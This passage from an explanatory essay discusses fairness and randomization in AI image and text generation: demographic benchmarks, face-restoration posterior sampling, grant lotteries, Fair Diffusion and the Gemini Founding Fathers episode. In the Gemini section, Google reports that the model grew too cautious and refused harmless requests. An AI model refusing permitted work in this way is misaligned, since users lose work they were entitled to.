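| Kimi K3 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

All the models are far from both targets. Switching the target lowers each overall score by only 0.04 to 0.07, and the only change in the ranking is that Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max exchange the last two places. But the overall scores hide changes several times larger in the individual scores, because increases and decreases cancel out. The last column gives the average size of these changes, where each individual score covers one attribute, job, place and format, such as the religion of Brazilian nurses in stories.

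Overall scores fell only a little under equal weighting because a rise in the other scores, on average, offset much of the large drop for sexual orientation. Measured against population shares, the models' divergence scores for sexual orientation ran from 0.776 to 0.933, compared with 0.231 to 0.344 for religion. Between 94% and 98% of people in the relevant surveys are straight, so a divergence that high means straight characters were a small minority of the outputs. Equal weighting usually gives three of four categories to people who are not straight, which puts the target much closer to what the models produced.

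Anyone who wants a pass-or-fail verdict on a particular kind of output therefore needs to choose the target first. Zheng and colleagues tried maximum acceptable divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Depending on the model and the limit, switching the target changed the verdict for 12.8% to 40.0% of the benchmark, by weight.

The benchmark is better evidence of this sensitivity than of how models behave in ordinary use. Telling a model to state four demographic details may change which details it selects. In a follow-up experiment, asking for one detail at a time often gave different shares. Results also differed by language in a preliminary test of one model, where women made up 68% of the characters for English prompts and 43% for matching Chinese ones.

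### What users say they want

Richter and colleagues recruited 719 people in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and first had them estimate 15 statistics. Six were the share of men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists, and the other nine disguised the study's purpose. (Participants estimated that 79% of kindergartners were women, so they evidently took the word to mean teachers.) The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the six categories and showed them 11 AI-generated pictures, each showing ten people from that category, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten. Participants indicated which mix was appropriate.

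On average, people's answers were close to the shares they believed to be real. In every category, the average answer differed significantly from an even split and leaned towards the sex that participants thought more common. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average share that people considered appropriate did not differ significantly from the average share they believed real. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, the appropriate share was somewhat closer to even. Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with high and low scores on a scale of sexist attitudes.

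Individual answers varied more. The table sorts them by the share that participants thought appropriate for the more common sex (men, for CEOs).

| Appropriate share of the more common sex | All six categories | CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| The share they believed real | 26% | 18% |
| Lower than that, but above half | 24% | 43% |
| Exactly half | 5% | 5% |
| Less than half | 12% | 16% |
| Higher than the share they believed real | 27% | 12% |
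| Left out, because they did not think that sex more common | 6% | 6% |

Only 5% wanted parity, while 26% matched their own estimate exactly. Richter and colleagues regard 26% as a minimum because two-thirds of the people who favoured the more common sex without matching their estimate missed it by ten percentage points, the smallest possible amount, and some may have forgotten their earlier answer. Forgetting plausibly explains some of these near misses, but it can't explain all of them. In 14% of all answers, people wanted all ten figures to be of the more common sex although they didn't believe the real share was 100%. Someone who believed that 90% of firefighters were men and chose the picture of ten men missed by ten points, but may have wanted typical examples rather than an accurate mix.

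The CEO results fit the headline least well. Of those participants, 64% wanted more women than they believed there were, and most of them still wanted fewer than half. On average, they estimated that 80% of CEOs were men and considered about 66% appropriate. Pictures matching that preference would show 34% women, almost exactly the real share in the labour force statistics, while a system that matched what these users believed would show only 20%.

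So a preference for realism does not settle whether a designer should follow the statistics or people's impressions of them. The experiment also differed from ordinary use, because participants judged group pictures of ten people, whereas most requests for a CEO produce one figure at a time. Someone who likes a realistic group picture may have no view on how often each kind of person should appear across a million separate pictures.

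Even a clear preference among users would not settle the ethics, as Richter and colleagues say. A pattern of pictures also affects people who didn't ask for them. If it discourages girls from certain careers, its popularity with most users does not justify the harm to those girls. Earlier pictures may also have partly shaped users' preferences, so a system that followed those preferences would be repeating its own influence. Richter and colleagues suggest that people might answer differently after thinking about the principles involved. They ask designers who depart from users' expectations to state their value judgments openly, and it seems reasonable to ask the same of designers who follow those expectations.

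### Letting the user set the target

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system for image generators that lets each user choose the target, which can be equal shares, real statistics for a country or the world, or shares of their own. If the user wants statistics, a language model looks them up and reports its sources and its confidence. In the paper's example, the target for "doctor" is 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Where no reliable figures exist, as for "a smiling person", the system gives six skin types equal shares unless the user specifies something else. Once the target is set, the system writes a separate prompt for each group, divides the pictures among the groups, and records the target so that anyone can check the results against it.

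Nizam and Davis do not claim to have found the correct target, and making the choice visible is better than leaving it to the training data. But this gives the decision to the user, who may not be the person with the most at stake. Many users will also never open the settings, so the default will remain the target for most pictures.

The system divides the pictures among groups by multiplying each group's share by the number of pictures and rounding to the nearest whole number. With the target for doctors, a request for one picture would always produce a White doctor, and a request for four would produce two White doctors, one Asian doctor and one from the remaining groups. Black doctors would never appear in requests this small, although their target share is 5.8%. If the system drew each doctor's group at random with the same probabilities, about one picture in 17 would show a Black doctor,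 however few pictures each user requested.

### Fairness and prediction

Frequency matching is a poor way to guess, even though it can seem accurate. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two buttons, one that wins 70% of the time and one that wins 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who matches the frequencies by pressing it on 70% of tries wins only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

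People often match anyway. In experiments by Saldana and colleagues, human participants tended to match when there were two options, but came closer to always choosing the best one when there were three. Guinea baboons mostly chose the best option in both versions. The researchers think people match because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence, and give up when the search becomes too hard.

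In general, if the commoner outcome has probability *p*, matching lowers the success rate by

*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The loss is zero when the two outcomes are equally likely and peaks at 12.5 percentage points when *p* is 75%. Someone guessing the sex of a real American chief executive, with no other information, would be right 67% of the time by always answering "man" and 56% of the time by matching.

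An invented CEO has no actual sex for the system to guess, so this loss does not arise. For the same reason, nobody can defend an all-male default by saying it is right more often. Frequency matching can make a collection of pictures accurate about a workforce, but it doesn't make any one picture more accurate than another.

The loss does occur when users have a preference they haven't stated. If their tastes split 60 to 40, a system that matches that split sometimes gives the minority what it wants, but it satisfies 52 percent of users on average, eight percentage points fewer than if it always chose the majority's preference.

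## Reconstructing a real person from an ambiguous input

A request to reconstruct a blurred photograph of a real person has a right answer, unlike a request for a picture of an invented CEO. The blur hides that answer, but the person in the photograph can object to a wrong one. In June 2020 an online tool called Face Depixelizer turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. The OECD's *AI Image Reconstruction Tool Exposes Racial Bias by Turning Black Faces White* (2020) recorded that the tool repeatedly did this with pictures of Black people. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white (can and can’t)* (2020) described similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

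The tool used PULSE, a method developed by a group of undergraduates at Duke University, according to Vice. *PULSE* (2020) searches the faces that an image generator can produce for one that matches the input when shrunk to the same size, rather than removing blur from the input itself. Many different faces would match, but the user sees only one. In notes published with the *PULSE* code, the developers acknowledged that it produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, and suggested that this probably came from the generator's training data.

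Jalal and colleagues agree that the data were unbalanced, but argue that the way a system selects a face can make the imbalance far worse.

### Why the likeliest answer is always a dog

Their example uses animals. Suppose that 80% of the pictures a system receives show dogs and 20% show cats. The blur is so heavy that even the most cat-like result is only twice as probable for a cat as for a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a picture shows a dog is

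0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

For any other blurred picture, the probability of a dog is even higher. A system that maximizes accuracy therefore always outputs a dog. It is right 80% of the time, more often than frequency matching would be, but it reconstructs every cat as a dog.

### Four standards for a reconstruction

Let *x* be the true picture, *y* the blurred version and *x̂* the reconstruction, and let *c<sub>i</sub>* be one of the groups that people care about. Jalal and colleagues define four criteria:

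1. Representation demographic parity: Pr(*x̂* ∈ *c<sub>i</sub>* | *x* ∈ *c<sub>i</sub>*) is the same for every group. Cats are as likely to come out as cats as dogs are to come out as dogs.
2. Proportional representation: Pr(*x̂* ∈ *c<sub>i</sub>*) = Pr(*x* ∈ *c<sub>i</sub>*) for every group. If 20% of the originals show cats, so do 20% of the outputs.
3. Conditional proportional representation: Pr(*x̂* ∈ *c<sub>i</sub>* | *y*) = Pr(*x* ∈ *c<sub>i</sub>* | *y*) for every group and every blurred picture. Among all the originals that blur into the same picture, the outputs have the same shares as the originals.
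4. Symmetric pairwise error: Pr(*x̂* ∈ *c<sub>i</sub>*, *x* ∈ *c<sub>j</sub>*) = Pr(*x̂* ∈ *c<sub>j</sub>*, *x* ∈ *c<sub>i</sub>*) for every pair of groups. The number of cats that come out as dogs equals the number of dogs that come out as cats.

Extending the example shows how the criteria differ. Suppose the blur turns each of 2,700 pictures, 2,160 of dogs and 540 of cats, into either a cat-like smudge or a dog-like smudge. Two-thirds of the cats become cat-like smudges and two-thirds of the dogs become dog-like ones. The cat-like smudges then come from 360 cats and 720 dogs, and the dog-like smudges from 180 cats and 1,440 dogs.

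Conditional proportional representation requires the system to turn a cat-like blurred picture into a cat one-third of the time, and a dog-like one into a cat one-ninth of the time. A system without randomness always gives the same output for the same picture, so it produces a cat either always or never. To meet the criterion, the system therefore has to randomize whenever the input leaves the subject's group uncertain.

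### Drawing from the possible originals

Posterior sampling is a way of randomizing with the right probabilities. The posterior distribution gives the probability of each possible original once the blurred picture is known:

*p*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(*x*) / *p*(*y*)

The prior, *p*(*x*), is how common each picture is before anyone looks at the blur, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how probable the blur is given that picture. The system draws one complete picture from this distribution. Jalal and colleagues approximate the draw with Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and changes the picture in many small steps. Each step moves the picture towards more probable ones and adds a little noise. Without the added noise, the procedure would move towards a single most probable picture.

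Posterior sampling meets conditional proportional representation without a list of groups. The system draws whole pictures, and a group is a set of pictures, so if each picture has the correct probability, every group does too. Jalal and colleagues call a method "oblivious" if it meets a criterion for every possible grouping without being given the groupings. They prove that posterior sampling is the only method that can do this for conditional proportional representation. Any method that gives every set of pictures its posterior probability is sampling from the posterior.

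For one fixed grouping, other methods also qualify, including some very bad ones. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, imagine a system that can always tell the species from the blur. It restores cats in all their variety but turns every blurred dog into the same dog picture. With cats and dogs as the only groups, this system meets the first three criteria, even though it is useless for restoring pictures of dogs. It would fail the oblivious version, which also applies to groups such as spaniels and terriers.

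Posterior sampling also satisfies symmetric pairwise error. Given the blurred picture, the original and the reconstruction are two independent draws from the same distribution, so a cat reconstructed as a dog is as probable as a dog reconstructed as a cat. If the errors between every pair of groups balance, each group gains as many members as it loses, so proportional representation follows.

### Which standards conflict

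The table compares three methods on the 2,700 pictures. The third also uses posterior sampling, but with a prior in which cats and dogs are equally common.

| Method | Cats shown as dogs | Dogs shown as cats | Cats restored as cats | Dogs restored as dogs | Cats among the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest species every time | 540 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Posterior sampling | 400 | 400 | 26% | 81% | 20% |
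| Posterior sampling, equal prior | 240 | 960 | 56% | 56% | 47% |

Ordinary posterior sampling meets every criterion except representation demographic parity. The equal prior achieves that parity but fails the other three criteria and raises the total number of errors from 800 to 1,200.

No method could have met both parity and proportional representation here. Jalal and colleagues prove that the two are incompatible whenever one group makes up more than half of the originals and the blurred images do not always distinguish it from the rest. Suppose a better system restored 90% of the dogs and 90% of the cats correctly. Dogs would make up 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of its outputs, below their true 80%. At equal error rates, the majority always loses more members than it gains. The conflict disappears with two groups of equal size, because equal numbers of errors are then also equal rates.

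For any fixed list of groups that don't overlap, some reweighting of the prior achieves parity. But the designer has to know the list. A system that achieves parity with South and East Asians listed separately can lose it when they are merged, because restoring a South Asian person as East Asian then counts as a success. That raises the merged group's success rate but no other group's. Jalal and colleagues show that only perfect reconstruction achieves parity under every grouping.

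A member of the minority may still care about parity. Posterior sampling reconstructs 74% of the cats in the example as dogs, but only 19% of the dogs as cats. Jalal and colleagues accept that equal numbers of errors always mean a higher error rate for the smaller of two groups. They defend the method as treating individuals equally, but acknowledge that it conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities should get particular attention.

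### The original experiments

Jalal and colleagues tested these ideas in 2021 with image generators that are now old. They trained three versions of a generator on different mixtures of cats and dogs, shrank test pictures to as little as one pixel, and used PULSE and posterior sampling to enlarge them again. Each test set had the same mixture as the training data. These are the errors for pictures of 8 × 8 pixels:

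| Cats in the data | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Posterior sampling: cats wrong | Posterior sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 50% | 160 of 500 | 179 of 500 | 119 of 500 | 146 of 500 |
| 80% | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

PULSE got 81% of the cats wrong when cats were the minority but almost none when they were the majority, so it has no particular difficulty with cats. Posterior sampling made roughly equal numbers of errors on each species. It made more errors overall than PULSE in the two unbalanced tests (129 against 111, and 165 against 124) but fewer in the balanced one.

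The one-pixel test is a useful check because a single pixel carries almost no information about the species. If cats are 20% of the data, a posterior sampler should guess "cat" 20% of the time, getting about 100 of the 125 cats and 100 of the 500 dogs wrong. The actual errors were 102 cats and 106 dogs.

The results for human faces were similar but came from smaller samples. Jalal and colleagues shrank 500 portraits by a factor of 32 in each direction and compared children and adults with and without glasses. For most pairs of groups, errors in one direction roughly matched errors in the other. But the method placed only 5 of the 10 children with glasses in the right group, compared with 282 of the 301 adults without glasses. Posterior sampling also used a different generator from PULSE in the face tests, so its better-looking reconstruction of Obama can't be credited to the sampling alone.

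### Later tests

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, ran a larger comparison of five methods. They trained each one twice, once on faces spread roughly evenly across seven racial categories and once on a set in which more than 80% were labelled White. The test set had 200 faces from each category, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. They used a classifier to check whether each restored face belonged to the same category as the original.

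| Method | Wrong category after mostly White training | Wrong category after balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, adapted for fairness | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM, a diffusion method | 68% | 36% |

Posterior sampling was the least sensitive to unbalanced training data, although its images tended to be blurry. Every method failed statistical tests of representation demographic parity and proportional representation, even when trained on balanced data. The failures after training on mostly White faces are less surprising for a posterior sampler, since the test faces came from a population quite unlike its prior. Some apparent errors may also come from the classifier, which is right only about 71% of the time on the full dataset.

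Laszkiewicz and colleagues also averaged many faces, shrank the averages to 4 × 4 pixels, which left almost no trace of race, and used three methods to restore each one 100 times. The methods had been trained mostly on White faces, and the most common racial category made up about 97% of the outputs for PULSE, 94% for DDRM and 71% for posterior sampling. They counted all three as failures because their target for such inputs is equal shares of each race. Under conditional proportional representation, the outputs should instead match the population, so if more than 80% of people are White, an uninformative blur should produce a White face more than 80% of the time. By that standard, posterior sampling's 71% is, if anything, too low for the population it learned from.

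Even after training on balanced data, PULSE did badly on the uninformative faces, producing almost only Southeast Asian and Latino faces. This supports the earlier claim that unbalanced data were only part of the problem.

Ohayon and colleagues tested eleven restoration systems on artificial portraits of young and old people, Asian and non-Asian. Most systems looked fair by the standard of parity because they restored old Asian and old non-Asian people as members of their own group at similar rates, which were near zero for the smallest inputs. But the systems preserved the ethnicity of old non-Asian people better, and combining age and ethnicity into one category hid this. The researchers propose comparing the distribution of restored faces with the distribution of real faces for each group, and requiring the distance between the two to be equal across groups. This measure detected the difference.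 However, if one group is a majority, a system whose outputs overall match real pictures perfectly cannot achieve equal distances unless every distance is zero.

Diffusion Posterior Sampling, which one of the eleven systems uses, may not sample from the posterior, despite its name. It is a popular technique that steers an image generator towards pictures consistent with the input. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used it to draw 50 enlargements of an image and found that these varied far less than enlargements from a model trained for the task. They conclude that the technique behaves more like a search for the most probable picture, which is the approach that leads the accuracy-maximizing system to produce dogs every time.

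In *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this technique and two related ones on artificial problems with known answers. The methods gave the possible answers the wrong relative weights and sometimes produced answers that contradicted the input. This happened even with a perfect prior, so better training data would not fix it. Jalal and colleagues' proofs apply to exact posterior sampling, so an approximation needs testing before it can be trusted as much.

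Systems can also change a person's appearance even when the photograph is clear. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three recent portrait editors 84 such photographs and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor. None mentioned race or skin. AI judges found lighter skin in 72–75% of the edited pictures of Black and Indian people, compared with 44% for White people. Human raters saw a smaller shift on average, but also found racial differences. Randomizing the skin tone would not help, because the photograph already shows it, and any change to it that the user didn't ask for is an error.

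### What a draw cannot repair

Posterior sampling may still show Obama as a white man. Jalal and colleagues say that every picture that could have produced the blur gets a chance of being represented. This resembles the lottery between two patients who need one kidney, except that both patients exist, while only one person is in the photograph and the other candidates are faces that might have been there. If the output misrepresents that person, it is little comfort that a draw was responsible. The argument for randomizing is stronger when many people use the system. Some of their photographs will blur into the same pixels, and a fixed rule would misrepresent the same kind of person every time. The system cannot tell these users apart, so it can spread the errors among them only by drawing at random.

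The chances also depend heavily on the prior. The most cat-like smudge in the example has a 67% chance of being reconstructed as a cat if half of all pictures show cats, 33% if a fifth do, and 10% if a twentieth do. In practice, the prior comes from whatever faces the developers could collect. *Towards Unsupervised Blind Face Restoration using Diffusion Prior* (2024) describes models built on 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr and a set of celebrity portraits, and warns that they inherit the imbalances of gender, ethnicity and age in both datasets.

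Choosing a reference population for invented CEOs is partly a moral question, but the right prior for restoration is a matter of fact. It should describe the people whose photographs the system receives. A family restoring an old album can narrow that prior much further than any public dataset can, because they know who their relatives were. Many people recognized Obama at once in the pixelated photo, so the picture wasn't ambiguous to them. A system with the same knowledge would have had little reason to randomize over his race.

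Mistakes matter most when someone uses a restored face to identify a stranger. PULSE makes imaginary faces and cannot reveal who was in a photograph, as its developers emphasized. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents a later restoration method, warns that no method preserves identity perfectly and that a changed face will mislead anyone who tries to recognize the person. Researchers are nonetheless building restoration systems for surveillance images. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) describes one for faces with fewer than 30 pixels between the eyes. It removes noise and then generates the missing fine detail, under constraints meant to preserve identity.

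A random draw is dangerous here because its output looks like evidence. The sharp eyes and jaw in the reconstruction may come mostly from the prior, but an investigator sees a particular man. Two investigators who process the same frame could end up looking for different people, and an investigator who reruns the system could stop at a face that resembles the suspect.

*Bridging Information Asymmetry* (2026) treats this randomness as a defect wherever identity matters, and proposes a system that always gives the same output for the same input. That would stop investigators from rerunning the system until it produced the face they wanted, but it cannot restore information that the camera never recorded. A consistent system can still be wrong, like the one that turns every cat into a dog. A wrong face that is identical on every run may be more convincing to a jury than one that keeps changing,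 so the original blurred frame is safer evidence than any single reconstruction.

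## Which outputs may enter the draw

When a system restores a blurred photograph of a face, the image rules out most faces. A request in words rarely rules out as much, so someone has to decide before the draw which outputs are acceptable. Fair odds won't correct a mistake in that decision, such as including closed charities in a draw between charities.

Research funders have worked on the same problem since at least 2013, when New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants by partial lottery. Reviewers screen the proposals, and the council then draws lots among those that pass.

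### Screening first, then drawing lots

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants this way since 2022. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, which about 60% pass, and the Academy draws the winners at random from those. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

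Much of that increase probably comes from a change in who applied, because the same group's share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. The group still gets a slightly smaller share of awards than of applications. An equal-chance draw could produce that gap only by luck, so if the gap persists, the screening must be causing it.

The Academy gives everybody above the threshold the same chance. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object that such a draw can fund a proposal and reject a clearly better one. They propose a requirement called ex post validity. If the plausible range for one proposal's quality lies entirely above another's, the funder may not select the weaker proposal without the stronger one.

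A narrower draw avoids most of this problem. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, use lots only for proposals close to the funding line. They estimate each proposal's true quality, *θ*, from the reviewers' scores, correcting for reviewers who mark more strictly than others. The expected rank of proposal *i* is then

*ER<sub>i</sub>* = 1 + Σ<sub>*k*≠*i*</sub> Pr(*θ<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *θ<sub>k</sub>*)

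If a proposal has two rivals, one with a 90% chance of being at least as good and one with a 40% chance, its expected rank is 2.3. The funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget can cover. For each proposal, Heyard and colleagues also calculate a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. A proposal enters the lottery only if its range includes the funding line.

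They applied the method to scores from a February 2020 call for junior fellowships, in which five panels had discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32. Three panels needed no lottery. In each of the other two, four proposals would have entered a lottery for two fellowships, so chance would have decided 4 of the 32 awards. The 50% range was a political choice to keep the lotteries small, and a wider range would have put more proposals into them.

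James Coe, an editor at the higher education website Wonkhe, doubts that proposals near the funding line are equal. In *Metascience comes of age*, he asks why a difference of one mark, or ten, should matter if a difference of 0.2 doesn't. That depends on how much the marks would change with other reviewers. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an analysis of 620 funded Australian grants, 59% of which would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. When marks are that unstable, differences of 0.2 mean little, but much larger ones can still be informative.

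Wang's own results show that a draw can miss more highly cited papers if it ignores reviewers' scores. Among 10,625 papers rejected by a machine learning conference, those with the highest average scores were later cited more than a random selection of the rejected papers would have been. Wang drew from all the rejected papers, whereas funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a screen, so the comparison is mainly a warning against screening too loosely.

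More careful screening can also make a lottery less necessary. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) reports that agreement between reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The unit considers the evidence too weak to call partial randomization highly effective. It is hard to find nine reviewers for every grant, but an AI system can often check a few more facts about two charities in seconds. A draw is a poor choice if the system could easily have found a reason to prefer one of them.

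Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder trusts its probabilities and aims only to fund the best proposals, some non-random choice always does at least as well on average as a lottery. They defend lotteries for funders who can't assign probabilities. Suppose a funder has one grant and two proposals, and can't tell which is better. Whichever proposal it chooses might be the worse one, while a coin toss guarantees a 50% chance of funding the better one. This argument for lotteries is about limiting the worst case, and it doesn't depend on either applicant having a claim to a fair chance.

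### The edge of the set

A partial lottery still has firm cut-offs at the edges of the group that enters the draw. Suppose a funder has two grants. It gives one to the best proposal and draws lots for the other between the next two, so each of those has a 50% chance. If one more point from a reviewer lifts a fourth proposal into the lottery, its chance jumps from zero to a third. Using data from two conferences and the Swiss foundation, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing lotteries.

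Their alternative makes the chance rise gradually with the score:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = min(1, max(0, *w* × *u<sub>i</sub>* + *b*))

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the candidate's score, *w* sets how steeply the chance rises with the score, and *b* is set so that the chances add up to the number of places. If there are two places, *w* is 2 and the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, then *b* is −0.6 and the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. Clearly weak candidates still have no chance and clearly strong ones are certain to win, but a small change in score now changes a candidate's chance only slightly.

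Odds that change gradually suit choices among restaurants or charities, which can be slightly better or worse than one another, but not requirements that an output either meets or fails. For example, adding "in 1943" to a request for a picture of soldiers changes the wording only slightly but should change the odds abruptly.

### Chance inside the prompt

Image systems began adding random draws to prompts before anyone had developed a comparable screening stage for them. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method called Fair Diffusion. It uses a lookup table of the kinds of prompt that need correcting, such as a request for a firefighter. When a prompt matches, the system randomly steers the image as it forms, either towards a female appearance and away from a male one or the reverse. The two directions are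 equally likely unless the operator sets different odds.

The lookup table is the only check on which outputs enter the draw, so an entry for "firefighter" could also match a request for the crew of a Victorian fire engine, unless someone had thought of that exception.

OpenAI used a less visible method in DALL·E 2. In July 2022 it announced a change meant to make the results reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender. Users worked out that the system was adding words to their prompts. When they asked for a person holding a sign, words such as "black" or "female" sometimes appeared on the sign. The system decided whether to add words based on whether the user had specified the person's race or gender, but the time and place in a prompt can also determine those details.

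A later method, FairT2I, replaces the lookup table with a language model. In *Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance*, Sakurai and Sato (2025) ask the model which attributes are likely to appear in pictures made from a prompt. The system then draws values for those attributes, and a second language model rewrites the prompt to include them. The draw can give every value the same probability or follow US employment statistics. In their tests on 50 occupations, FairT2I came closer than Fair Diffusion to equal shares of gender and race.

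For "a headshot of a psychologist", the language model listed nine categories, including race, clothing, facial hair and expression. But the attributes that tend to appear in a picture aren't necessarily the ones the user left open. One of the four options for clothing was a white coat, which many psychologists never wear. The options for facial hair were a beard, a moustache and clean-shaven, so if the system drew from each category separately with equal odds for each option, two-thirds of the women would have a beard or a moustache unless the second model corrected the combination. Each value may be acceptable on its own, but the acceptable set consists of complete outputs, so the screen has to check how the details fit together.

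### Gemini and the Founding Fathers

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of racially diverse people when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, 2024). Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

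In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He defended this for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, but said that users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests entirely.

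Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning used a random draw, but both faults concern which outputs counted as acceptable. The acceptable set for the Founding Fathers included people who could not have been there, and the system treated the harmless prompts as if they had no acceptable outputs.

The two historical requests also differ. The Founding Fathers were particular men whose appearance is recorded in surviving portraits. A picture of German soldiers can show invented men, so the system has some choice, but only within what is known about the army. A draw that follows the army's historical proportions would be suitable there.

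The problem that Google was trying to solve is real, even if the episode might suggest that randomization is unworkable for pictures of people. History, law, religion and local custom can all determine a detail of a picture, and nobody can list every case in advance. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem "inadequate representation" and lists randomization among the policy options, along with "a corridor of permissible output".

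The best reply to the objection is that Gemini's mistake was in the screening. A coin toss between two pictures of a dog walker would have been fine, but no choice of odds would have made the pictures of the Founding Fathers accurate. This reply is right about the cause, but it implies that nearly all the difficulty is in the screening, where even 99% accuracy would leave 10,000 mistakes in a million requests.

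Those mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. A user can see from a single picture that the screen wrongly admitted a historical request. When the screen wrongly excludes a request for a dog walker, the user still gets a plausible dog walker, and the bias shows up only across many pictures. Developers who respond mainly to complaints will therefore tend to exclude too much, which brings back the stereotypes the draw was supposed to prevent.

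### Equal options and options that cannot be compared

Some options pass every check and still don't belong in a draw together. Suppose a user can't decide between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains. They may be equally good for her, or she may be unable to compare them. Adding a $10 voucher to the mountain holiday can show which. If the holidays were exactly equal, the voucher would make the mountain holiday better, so if she is still torn, she had not judged them equal.

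Wanting to toss a coin between two options doesn't show whether a person considers them equal or can't rank them, and the person may also want to hedge. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment in which people bet on which of two shapes was larger and could randomize between the bets. To separate these motives, the experiment also asked people how high the chance of winning a lottery with the same prize would have to be before they no longer preferred each bet, and let them answer with a range. Many answers were consistent with ordinary probabilities, but some didn't fit even very general theories in which people can always rank their options.

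The difference matters if the same person has to decide repeatedly. The economist Eric Danan showed in *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) that someone who systematically randomizes between options they can't compare can fall into a money pump, a series of decisions that loses them money for nothing. Here is how that could happen to the user with the voucher:

1. She has the mountain holiday with the $10 voucher, and someone offers to swap it for the sea holiday. She can't compare them, so she tosses a coin.
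2. Once she has the sea holiday, someone offers to swap it for the mountain holiday without the voucher. She can't compare these either, and tosses again.
3. Once she has the mountain holiday without the voucher, someone offers her the voucher for $1. She accepts, because it is worth more than that to her.

She is back where she started, but a dollar poorer. She swaps on about half the coin tosses, so if the offers keep coming she loses about a dollar for every five of them. If the two basic holidays had been equal, she would have preferred the one with the voucher and refused the first swap. Danan concludes that randomizing does no harm when options are equal. When they can't be compared, she can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one, for example by keeping whatever she has.

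Random draws are riskier when an AI agent works for one person over several days than when a system answers each user once. A million people who each receive one random holiday suggestion don't keep swapping it for another. But if an agent draws a seaside holiday on Monday and books a flight, then draws again on Tuesday and gets the mountains, the user pays a cancellation fee. The agent should draw once and keep the result.

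A similar loss can arise across many users when the outputs they receive affect the same people. Suppose 10,000 donors each have $100 to give, and the system can't compare a charity for eye surgery with one for schooling. For half the donors, a sponsor will add $10 if they give to eye surgery. The extra $10 doesn't settle which charity is better, so the system tosses a coin for every donor.

| Method | Gifts to schooling | Gifts to eye surgery | Added by the sponsor |
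|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for every donor | About $500,000 | About $500,000 | About $25,000 |
| Sponsored gifts to eye surgery, the rest to schooling | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |

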